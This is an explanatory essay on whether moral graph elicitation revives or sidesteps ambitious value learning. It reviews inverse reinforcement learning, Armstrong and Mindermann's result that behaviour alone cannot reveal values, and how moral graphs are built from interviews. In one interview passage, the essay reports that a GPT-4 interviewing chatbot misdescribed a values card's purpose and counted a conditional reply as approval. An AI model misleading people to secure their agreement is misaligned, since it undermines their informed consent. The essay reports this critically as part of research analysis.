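# Does moral graph elicitation revive ambitious value learning or sidestep it?

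## What ambitious value learning was and what moral graphs propose

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. One of its long-standing proposals, ambitious value learning, is to infer human values from human behaviour, express them as a mathematical function, and build an AI that pursues them more capably than people can. Between late 2018 and early 2019, a series of arguments cast serious doubt on this proposal. Moral graph elicitation, which three researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute published in 2024, instead collects values by interviewing people about what they attend to in hard choices, then asking them which values are wiser than others.

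An AI meant to pursue human values needs a source for them, so it matters whether moral graph elicitation revives ambitious value learning or sidesteps it. If nobody can infer values from behaviour, the AI needs another source, possibly people's own judgments about wisdom. But if those judgments are as hard to interpret as behaviour, moral graphs have the same problem.

### A definition and the problem behind it

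In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah defined the proposal as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function for an AI to maximise. Moral graphs differ from this definition on more than one of its three parts.

The utility function is explicit. It is a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events, and it sits inside the AI as a distinct component, so that the AI picks whatever action it expects to score highest. Shah adopted this picture by fiat, noting only that people often justify it with theorems about rational choice. (A reward function, which scores each action in each situation, would serve equally well for Shah's purposes, provided the scores can depend on what happened earlier.)

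The function comes from data about what people do. Writing it by hand looks hopeless, since even small errors can lead to bad results once a capable system optimises for it. But machine learning is good at picking one hypothesis out of a vast number, so enough data about human behaviour might identify the right function.

Finally, the function has to be safe to maximise beyond the level of human performance, which is what makes the proposal ambitious. A system that has learned what people care about could make the world better for them than they could themselves, whereas a system that copies people can at best match them.

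Shah offered this as an answer to the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system. Defining the behaviour is a smaller task than producing it, so someone working on the problem may assume infinite computing power and any amount of data, including data from placing a person in a simulated world with false memories of their life so far. These assumptions remove practical worries, such as the AI acting on its utility function before the learning has settled, or the function becoming invalid in unfamiliar circumstances. If the proposal fails even under these assumptions, faster computers and larger datasets will not fix it.

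Narrow value learning has a much more modest aim, which is to produce behaviour that people want within some domain, with no guarantee outside it. In the simplest version, imitation, the system copies a supervisor. A system can also learn from people's preferences between examples of behaviour, and it can then outdo its supervisors, because people can often judge a performance that they could not give. A program that learns what food someone likes is very narrow, while one that learns a person's life goals and helps to achieve them is far less so. A narrow learner may never represent anyone's values explicitly. Most research on learning preferences is narrow, even where it uses techniques that an ambitious project would need.

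### Inverse reinforcement learning and the procrastinator

The main such technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the case where the behaviour is optimal and found that many reward functions fit even then. For instance, a function that gives every action the same score fits any behaviour. They chose among the candidates with a rule of thumb, preferring functions on which the observed behaviour scores as far above the alternatives as possible.

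Many later versions work with probabilities. The algorithm begins with a prior probability for each reward function R and updates it on the choices it observes:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(choices | R), the probability that someone with reward function R would make given choices, the algorithm has to assume a model of how people choose. In the usual model, people choose well but with some random noise. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility and α measures the person's reliability. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows their choices approach perfect ones.

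However, human error is often systematic, and this model can then go badly wrong. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing is tedious and lowers her utility by one unit. Finishing brings a reward that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay, and the algorithm has to infer how large that reward is to her. A fully rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or never. In the example, Alice cares about the paper but puts it off until the last possible day. After six days in which she relaxes, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she does finish, its estimate of the reward is little higher than it was at the start.

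Steinhardt and Evans analyzed the same data with a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which people give too little weight to delayed outcomes. In the standard formula, an outcome at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of the bias. This model never assigned a high probability to the hypothesis that Alice did not care.

The repair works because someone specified which mistake the algorithm should look for. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed that allowing for a bias can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same evidence. Their simulated diner went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian cafe once. A model that ignored temptation inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts, while one that allowed for it put the probability that the diner preferred the cafe at 0.59,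 only slightly better than even. People seem to allow for temptation without effort. The researchers showed 120 participants a diner who had earlier favoured the cafe and now either walked into the doughnut shop or took a longer route to avoid it. The participants rated explanations involving temptation highest.

On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah agreed with host Daniel Filan's summary of the difficulty: to figure out what people are trying to do, we need to figure out how they are trying to do it.

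### The case against the ambitious goal

Shah assembled the arguments in *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts by several researchers. It began with the launch of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter 31* (2018) announced the launch in early November, and the sequence ended in February 2019. Garriga Alonso's *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019), which introduced the posts to a reading group in Cambridge, called ambitious value learning the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety, and almost the only option for anyone who expects AI to pursue long-term goals. Shah told readers at the start of the sequence that ambitious value learning was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for".

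The argument starts from the wish for AI to exceed human performance. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano argued that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences, we would still not know how to work out what that person wants. More accurate prediction does not help, because a perfect predictor of human behaviour yields only a perfect imitator. To do better than the person, an AI has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard. This requires a mistake model, which is an account of when people's actions or statements fail to reflect their values. Christiano wrote that this model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

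Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that one cannot learn the mistake model and the values together from the same data without normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what someone wants or what counts as their error, which observation alone cannot supply.

The remaining option is to write a mistake model by hand, but people are so complicated that any model simple enough to write down will be wrong. Small errors in it can be harmful and hard to notice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time, so testing its predictive accuracy would barely reveal that it has misread their values. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate list the three most common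 models of how preferences relate to behaviour, all of which assume optimal or nearly optimal choice, and say the real relation is much more complex.

The sequence then discussed whether an advanced AI needs to maximise an explicit utility function, which Shah had assumed without argument. Its last part covered narrow value learning as an alternative.

*Future directions for ambitious value learning* (Shah, 2018) listed work that might still yield a utility function good enough to optimise, if not the true one. Researchers could adopt a mistake model and hope it is not too far off. They could look inside the brain for the structure of the planner, the process that turns what a person wants into what the person does. They could also build in assumptions about how behaviour relates to preference, for example that regret is bad, or that what people say about their values should mostly agree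 with what they do. Shah knew of no work that resolved conflicts between speech and action, but was optimistic about the idea. Shah thought uncertainty over utility functions, a popular suggestion, was less helpful for this purpose, because an AI that had taken in all the available evidence would still maximise a single function, the average of those it considered possible.

A reader of Shah's first post suggested that an AI begin by asking people how they want their lives to go while they work out what they value, and learn the full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this proposal also has a mistake model, which assumes that people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this better than most mistake models but still open to error, since people might ask for freedom from manipulation when they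 would be better off hearing an AI's arguments about what they care about. Shah counts speech as human behaviour, so asking people about their values, as moral graph elicitation does, does not by itself remove the need to say when they are mistaken.

### Moral graphs and three ways to read them

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose learning people's values by asking about them. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion, and steers the conversation away from slogans and towards what the participant pays attention to in choices of that kind. These things are then listed on a short values card with a title and a summary. Participants next read stories about someone who moves from one value to another and give a wisdom judgment, saying whether that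 person became wiser. The moral graph is a network of values cards, with arrows pointing towards the value participants judged wiser in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on a representative sample of 500 Americans. They present the graph as an alignment target, a data structure that can be turned into an objective for training a model, and leave the training to later work.

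A moral graph is explicit, as Shah's definition requires, but it is not a utility function, because it ranks values within contexts and does not score courses of events. It draws on what people say about their choices and about other people's growth, whereas inverse reinforcement learning draws mostly on what people do. It is unsettled whether a moral graph could safely guide a system far more capable than people. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could extend the graph with new values that humans would be able to check, but they concede that the method may do poorly in situations where no human has yet become wise.

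Wisdom judgments might supply the normative assumptions that ambitious value learning lacked. When someone says that a person became wiser by giving up one value for another, they imply that the earlier value was in some way deficient. This resembles a normative assumption, but it comes from the people concerned instead of a programmer. Alternatively, moral graphs might avoid the problem of separating wants from errors, because building them doesn't involve inferring a hidden utility function from behaviour. Or they might only move the problem, from deciding when people's actions are mistaken to deciding when their wisdom judgments are.

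Nobody has argued these positions against one another in quite this form. Klingefjord and colleagues do not cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Their remarks come closest to the view that the method avoids the problem, since they contrast it with "black box" approaches that observe people and simulate what they might want. They count among these a cooperative form of inverse reinforcement learning and coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. The view that moral graphs move the problem is an inference from Shah's reply to that reader, which predates their paper by more than five years.

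## The 2018 argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Whether wisdom judgments can supply what ambitious value learning lacked depends on what it lacked. Armstrong and Mindermann gave a mathematical answer in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which they presented in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They first give a short proof that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants. They spend most of the paper on the natural reply that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation.

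### Planners and reward functions

In the 2018 model, a person is a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. R represents what the person wants, using scores from −1 to 1, and p contains all of the person's good sense, biases and confusion. Applying p to R gives the person's policy, p(R), a complete list of what they do in every situation. A pair is compatible with a policy if it produces that policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to pick out the compatible pair that correctly describes the person.

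Armstrong and Mindermann assume an AI that already knows a person's whole policy and how the world responds to each action, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. On Shah's broad reading of behaviour, which includes talking, the policy also covers whatever the person would answer to any question.

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Knowing the policy therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that could produce π from some reward function remains possible.

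### A parent who nags

The problem arises even with planners that respond to what a person wants, not just with those that ignore the reward function, which describe nobody. For example, a parent whose child ignores homework can either nag or encourage. Reward function D, for discipline, scores nagging 1 and encouraging −1. Reward function C, for closeness, reverses those scores. If the parent nags, they could be a rational parent with D or an anti-rational parent with C, who always picks the action with the lowest score.

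Suppose an AI takes over the evening routine and has to choose between nagging and encouraging on the parent's behalf. Its regret is the best score it could have achieved under the parent's true reward function, minus the score it gets. If the parent wants D and the AI encourages, it scores −1 where it could have scored 1, so its regret is 2, the maximum. Its regret is also 2 if the parent wants C and the AI nags. Flipping a coin is safer, because the expected score is then 0 under either reward function, so the expected regret is always 1.

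No other strategy guarantees a lower regret. If the AI encourages with probability q, its regret is 2q under D and 2 − 2q under C. These add up to 2, so the larger is always at least 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied AI systems that receive false reward signals. Whatever policy π the AI follows, under some reward function its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

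max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Everitt and colleagues' proof works much like the example. They pair each possible world with a mirror image in which good and bad outcomes are swapped but the AI receives the same evidence, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. In the pair of worlds where most is at stake, the AI's two regrets add up to at least the maximum regret, so at least one of them must be half the maximum or more. The proof also covers policies that choose at random, such as the coin flip.

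This is a worst-case bound, and an AI with good grounds for thinking D much likelier than C would do well to nag. But it needs those grounds. When the planner is unknown, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to average the probability of the behaviour over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

Suppose the parent has one of the two planners, D and C are equally likely at the start, and the observer gives the rational planner a probability of 0.9. After seeing the parent nag, the observer will conclude that D is nine times as likely as C. That ratio comes entirely from the 0.9, which the observer assumed before seeing anything. An observer who started with 0.1 would conclude from the same evening that C was nine times as likely as D, and more evenings of nagging would not change either conclusion.

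Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every score, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so it does not matter which version an AI learns. Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen a person in only a few settings, and observing more settings can resolve them. But no number of settings will distinguish a rational parent with D from an anti-rational one with C. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's point that what ought to be never follows from what is without a further premise.

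### Why simplicity does not help

The main finding of the 2018 paper is that preferring simpler hypotheses does not help rule out the anti-rational parent, even though scientists often discard strange hypotheses this way. The same preference gets around most other results of the kind computer scientists call "no free lunch" theorems.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They then use the person's policy to construct three "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function. The first combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which outputs the policy regardless of the reward. This pair implies that the person wants nothing. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes whatever action scores highest at that moment, with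 a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, so the person would get everything right. The third reverses both parts. Its anti-greedy planner takes the lowest-scoring action and the person's actual choices score −1, so the person would get everything wrong.

All of these pairs predict that the parent nags:

| Planner | Score for nagging | Score for encouraging | What an AI maximising this reward would do |
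|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with D | 1 | −1 | Nag |
| Anti-rational, with C | −1 | 1 | Encourage |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Nag |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Encourage |

To prove that the degenerate pairs are simple, Armstrong and Mindermann compare them with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. They start with the shortest program that produces that pair. With a little more code, the program can run the pair's planner on its reward function to get the policy, then build any of the degenerate pairs from that policy. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that compares scores and keeps the highest. Each degenerate pair therefore takes at most slightly more code than the simplest compatible pair.

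A similar trick negates both parts of any pair. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. If (p, R) is a sensible account of someone, then (−p, −R) predicts exactly the same behaviour with hardly any extra code, but describes the person as wanting the opposite. An AI that adopted it would work against that person whenever it tried to help. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where the two did this work, said in its summary that an AI that favours simpler hypotheses will end up with simple but incorrect ones.

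Other measures of simplicity also fail to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs stay close to the minimum complexity when the measure counts running time as well as program length, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not exclude the degenerate pairs, because each has one very simple part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But a pair that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest could still meet this requirement, because its complexity can be divided between the two parts in any proportion.

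### What the paper proves and what it argues

A program's length depends on the programming language. The result would be false in a language where the single character "0" stood for the sensible pair and every other pair took pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the constructions above add at most a small constant c to a program's length. They leave the size of c to intuition and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

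The assumption seems mild, since ordinary languages have loops and minus signs. Choosing a language because it makes human values short to write would assume the answer. Still, even a small c can matter. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes the shorter hypothesis about a thousand times more probable. But the proof doesn't guarantee that such a difference would favour the sensible pair.

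For reasonable languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs, and that reversing a pair barely changes its complexity. Their Conjecture 9 states that the sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is not among the simplest. They can only argue for this informally, since a formal definition of a sensible pair would probably solve the whole problem.

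One argument is that human biases are detailed. In an anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair has to specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail alone does not set the sensible pair apart, because every compatible pair reproduces the policy, which already records what people would pay. For the argument to work, the sensible pair has to contain information that the policy lacks.

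Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person, who may assess their own values differently when the questions come in another order. When psychologists tested people on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed over which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair must take a side in each such dispute. They also point to the long and unsuccessful search for a simple rule that would derive people's wants from their behaviour. The rule economists often assume, that people want whatever they choose, would imply that anyone who misses an achievable goal wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this history as suggestive, not as proof.

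The argument from variation seems the strongest, since it identifies information that the policy does not contain. But the practical conclusion hardly depends on the conjecture. If the conjecture were false, the sensible pair would be among the simplest, but so would its reversal and the three degenerate pairs, and simplicity would still be a poor guide to which pair was right.

### Normative assumptions

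Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs a normative assumption, which no observation could supply. Assumptions of this kind, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, direct an algorithm towards good explanations of behaviour.

Some assumptions are easy to accept. For example, assuming that people's actions usually serve their aims rules out the anti-rational parent. But it does not distinguish a parent who wants discipline from an ordinary parent who wants closeness and nags out of tiredness. To tell them apart, someone has to decide whether the nagging is a lapse.

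Every day, people judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to AI systems. If people can nevertheless tell these things, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. This is evidence that people already have usable normative assumptions, but weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, since people might agree because they make the same errors.

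Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to find a minimal set of normative assumptions from which an AI could infer the rest, given enough data. Noisy rationality assumes too much about people and simplicity assumes too little, but many assumptions fall between them.

### Alice's poker game

An observer might hope to avoid normative assumptions by looking inside the person. Shah later listed this as a possible way forward. Armstrong and Mindermann test it with a story about poker.

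Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. Her choice fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

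Alice is rational on both accounts, which differ in what she wants and how she estimates Bob's hand. Unlike the nagging parent example, this one doesn't need an anti-rational planner to make opposite wants produce the same action. So even an observer who assumes that nobody is anti-rational cannot tell from this one decision what she wants.

Now suppose Alice runs on a computer program that we can read. In one version, a function called "card estimate" calculates her chance of winning, and she calls if it is above one half. In the other, a function called "player estimate" calculates that chance from Bob's behaviour, and she calls if it is below one half. Alice seems to want money in the first version and Bob in the second, but only if the names are accurate. If the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually tracked her chance of losing, we would draw the opposite conclusion. A brain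 has no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each pattern of activity stands for.

If Alice were human, we could watch her play other hands, including some where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would settle the matter in practice, but add that we would rely on a great many normative assumptions to interpret what we saw.

### Learning biases and rewards together

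Several researchers have since studied how much an algorithm can learn with some assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to infer both the planner and the reward function of simulated people. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This was not enough, because a person who minimises −R in every task behaves just like one who maximises R. So they added either the assumption that people are close to optimal, or knowledge of what people wanted in some of the tasks.

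Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some discounted the future hyperbolically. The system inferred reward functions from 8,000 demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by optimising them.

Without either extra assumption, the system earned roughly zero reward on average. Shah told Filan in 2020 that a reward function picked at random would do about as well. With one of the assumptions, learning the biases worked better than wrongly assuming that people were optimal or noisily rational. But the neural network planned imprecisely, which lost more reward than learning the biases gained. For a demonstrator with no bias, an exact model of the planner led to 98.1% of the maximum reward. The learned planners reached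 86.9% when the system knew some of the rewards and 86.2% when it assumed near-optimal behaviour. The assumptions therefore got around the theorem, but only in small simulations with no real people. By 2020, Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone, and optimising it perfectly, would not work.

A bias can even be useful to an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards nearby, and so reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes how Gong and Zhang infer people's rewards together with their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. In both cases the researchers decide beforehand what kind of mistake people make.

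### When behaviour does identify a reward function

Other researchers have asked what behaviour reveals if the observer already knows the planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey their results along with older work in economics, where the usual assumption is that people choose rationally apart from some random variation. Even then, as Ng and Russell found, many reward functions fit. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation. A person with reward function r behaves exactly like one with

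r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s)

where β is the weight on the future. The extra terms in effect pay people for arriving in a situation and charge them the same amount for leaving, so no plan becomes more attractive than before. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data on the same behaviour removes this ambiguity.

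One member of this family scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. It fits any behaviour perfectly and closely resembles the greedy pair, which also rewards people for whatever they do.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as actions keep the same consequences. If the consequences change, two reward functions that used to imply the same behaviour may imply different behaviour. This matters for ambitious value learning because an AI with abilities that people lack could bring about outcomes that no human action could.

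Observing people in several environments helps to identify their rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify them up to a constant. They also cite a proof by Rolland and colleagues that a learned reward function can sometimes carry over to new environments even when the rewards are not fully identified. But both proofs assume that the observer knows how people turn their rewards into choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does not know this. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on telling whether such people fail to optimise or hold irrational beliefs. They conclude that identification requires strong prior assumptions, which are hard to verify.

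### Recent work on imperfect agents

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, have since shown how to learn from several people who all behave suboptimally. The researchers specify a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour. They keep only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit, so each new demonstrator can only narrow the set. If the demonstrators cover enough of the possibilities, the method recovers rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody came close to it.

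The declared limits are normative assumptions expressed as numbers. The guarantees fail if a limit is too strict, and demonstrations alone cannot show whether a limit is too strict. A reward function that scores everything equally also passes every test, as it did in the indifferent pair, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules to exclude it.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study an observer who sees a person's choices but not the results. Suppose one slot machine pays out on 80% of pulls and another on 40%, and a gambler notices only half of the payouts. This gambler behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose machines pay out on 40% and 20% of pulls, provided both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that looks only at choices can tell such people apart better than guessing.

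An observer who intervenes can sometimes learn more than one who only watches. If a machine stops paying out, an unbiased gambler eventually gives up on it, while one with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that for a gambler who is already confident enough in a machine, a finite run of forced failures will reveal this bias with as little error as the observer likes. The test doesn't work for the gambler who misses half of the payouts, because a machine that is forced to fail produces none.

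The 2018 result still applies here. The observer chooses between two kinds of gambler that the researchers defined in advance, whereas Theorem 1 allows any planner. And in Armstrong and Mindermann's model, the observer already knows the whole policy, including how the person would respond to every intervention.

What counts as a bias can depend on the model. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) took choices from an artificial agent that used Bayesian inference, a standard of unbiased learning, and fitted them with Q-learning, a model that psychologists often use for human data. The agent appeared to have positivity and confirmation biases, which psychologists commonly report in people. A value learner that relied on the Q-learning model would have corrected for mistakes that the agent never made.

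Developers who train language models on people's ratings face a similar choice. Some methods adjust a rater's assumed reliability for the type of feedback or the rater's expertise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that an adjustment based only on the situation also discounts the answers of raters who avoided the bias. To prevent this, a developer needs a way to recognise those answers.

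Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) also studied language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, having them play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. They estimated each model's preferences together with its decision errors, such as limited planning and a tendency to repeat earlier moves. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, while preferences from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict play. However, the researchers had specified the possible preferences and errors themselves. Successful prediction cannot show that they separated the two correctly, because every pair of preferences and errors that fits the behaviour predicts it equally well.

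Language models might also supply the missing assumptions. They have learned from a lot of text in which people explain why others act as they do, so they have probably absorbed many of the assumptions that people share. An AI could use these assumptions to choose among compatible pairs without contradicting the theorem. But the AI would have to treat those explanations as mostly correct, which is itself a normative assumption.

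## How a moral graph is made from interviews and wisdom judgments

An observer cannot tell from a parent's behaviour alone whether nagging is a lapse. Moral graph elicitation turns to people's own judgments instead.

### From a scenario to a values card

The procedure starts with a scenario, a situation in which it is unclear how a language model should behave. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote three divisive scenarios for their trial, and each participant picked one. In the first, a parent tells ChatGPT that their ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and asks how to make him behave properly. In another, a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

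The participant first writes what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. This is usually a goal, a rule or a slogan. A chatbot built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then asks questions until it can describe what the participant pays attention to in choices of that kind. It usually begins by asking directly. If the participant offers a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If they get stuck, it can ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for living by it.

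The answers become a list of attentional policies, the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. The idea comes from research that treats a choice as a series of smaller decisions to keep or reject an option. On this view, what people pay attention to along the way shows how they choose.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a shared context of choice. A policy is constitutive if the person regards it as part of living well and not merely as a means. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Being open matters only as a means to having dinner, but the person cherishes the intimacy. The chatbot is supposed to check each item and keep only the constitutive policies.

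Under this definition, a familiar word like "honesty" can cover several values. One person who cares about honesty may notice whether their words feel true as they speak. Another may watch for phrases that a listener could misunderstand, and a third may keep track of how strong the evidence is. All three would agree that honesty matters, but they would act differently, and a language model would need information about which kind of honesty they meant.

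GPT-4 writes the list up as a values card, which the participant can edit until satisfied. Two cards from the parenting scenario recur in the paper's explanation of the method. "Inspiring Discipline" lists four things to attend to: examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

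Both cards describe what ChatGPT should attend to in its user, although the scenario is about what a parent should do with a child. Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants which values they would use themselves when responding, and acknowledge that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from those for a human in the same role, such as a therapist. The filter also seems to have let through "Strategies for instilling discipline", which reads like a list of means. Nothing on the card explains why attending to them would be part of living well.

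The only interview published in full comes from the abortion scenario. The participant began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. When the chatbot pressed for a personal story, the participant recalled a time when they thought they were pregnant and would have had an abortion. They said they had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which asks ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

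The participant objected that the card should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to the participant and would not guide conversations with all users. It then treated "Yes but only with fellow Christians" as approval, though the card contains no such condition and the project aims for a single model that people of every group would consider wise. The interview did move the participant from a slogan to a more personal account, but the participant accepted the card after hearing a misleading description of its purpose.

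### Merging cards that describe the same value

People may describe the same value in different words, and a graph that treated each version as a separate value would be hard to use. So before a participant sees a new card, the software compares it with a pool of existing ones. It converts each card's attentional policies into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks out the cards with the closest embeddings. Klingefjord and colleagues leave the title and summary out of this comparison because they regard the attentional policies as the important part of a card.

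A language model then decides whether any of the nearby cards expresses the same value. The written criteria for a match are strict. People who followed either card's list would have to pay attention to exactly the same things, and each card's author would have to feel that the other card fully captured what they cared about. The two cards should also be about equally detailed, and both authors should be willing to treat any remaining difference as an oversight.

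If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card in place of their own and says how well it represents them. If not, the new card joins the pool. The model therefore predicts how people would feel about each other's cards, but participants can check its predictions. In the trial, 95% said that their card after merging represented them well.

### Stories about becoming wiser

The cards alone don't determine what a model should do when two values conflict, so the next step is to find out which values people consider wiser. By the paper's definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, after learning to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B with other important values. Klingefjord and colleagues draw these ideas from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang.

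Under this definition, a wiser value is more than a preferred one. Curiosity is wiser than discipline only if a parent who has learned to spark curiosity has thereby taken care of whatever made discipline seem important. A parent may like curiosity better and still think that children need discipline for something curiosity doesn't provide. For that parent, curiosity isn't the wiser value.

Klingefjord and colleagues call such a change a gain in wisdom and contrast it with a shift in focus, where someone decides that something fundamentally different matters. They treat the move from discipline to curiosity as a gain, because both values are meant to give a sense of achievement and curiosity does so more effectively. A parent who moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment has shifted focus. Participants judged neither value better than the other, and no third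 value showed when each should apply.

Most people would find it hard to apply this definition to a pair of cards, so participants judge a story instead. A language model first groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another. For each pair, GPT-4 answers three questions in order. For discipline and curiosity, in the context "when motivation is an issue", its answers were roughly as follows:

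1. What were both values really about? The person wanted to instil discipline in order to foster achievement and personal growth.
2. What has become clearer about the first value? Curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.
3. How do the old attentional policies apply to the new value? Curious people can also serve as inspiring examples. Guiding someone towards their passions replaces strategies for instilling discipline, and the achievement that follows can be more fulfilling.

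GPT-4 turns these answers into a short first-person story. The narrator used to believe that discipline was the key to success, stuck to routines and often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of eager research that the narrator didn't have to force. The narrator concludes that sparking curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

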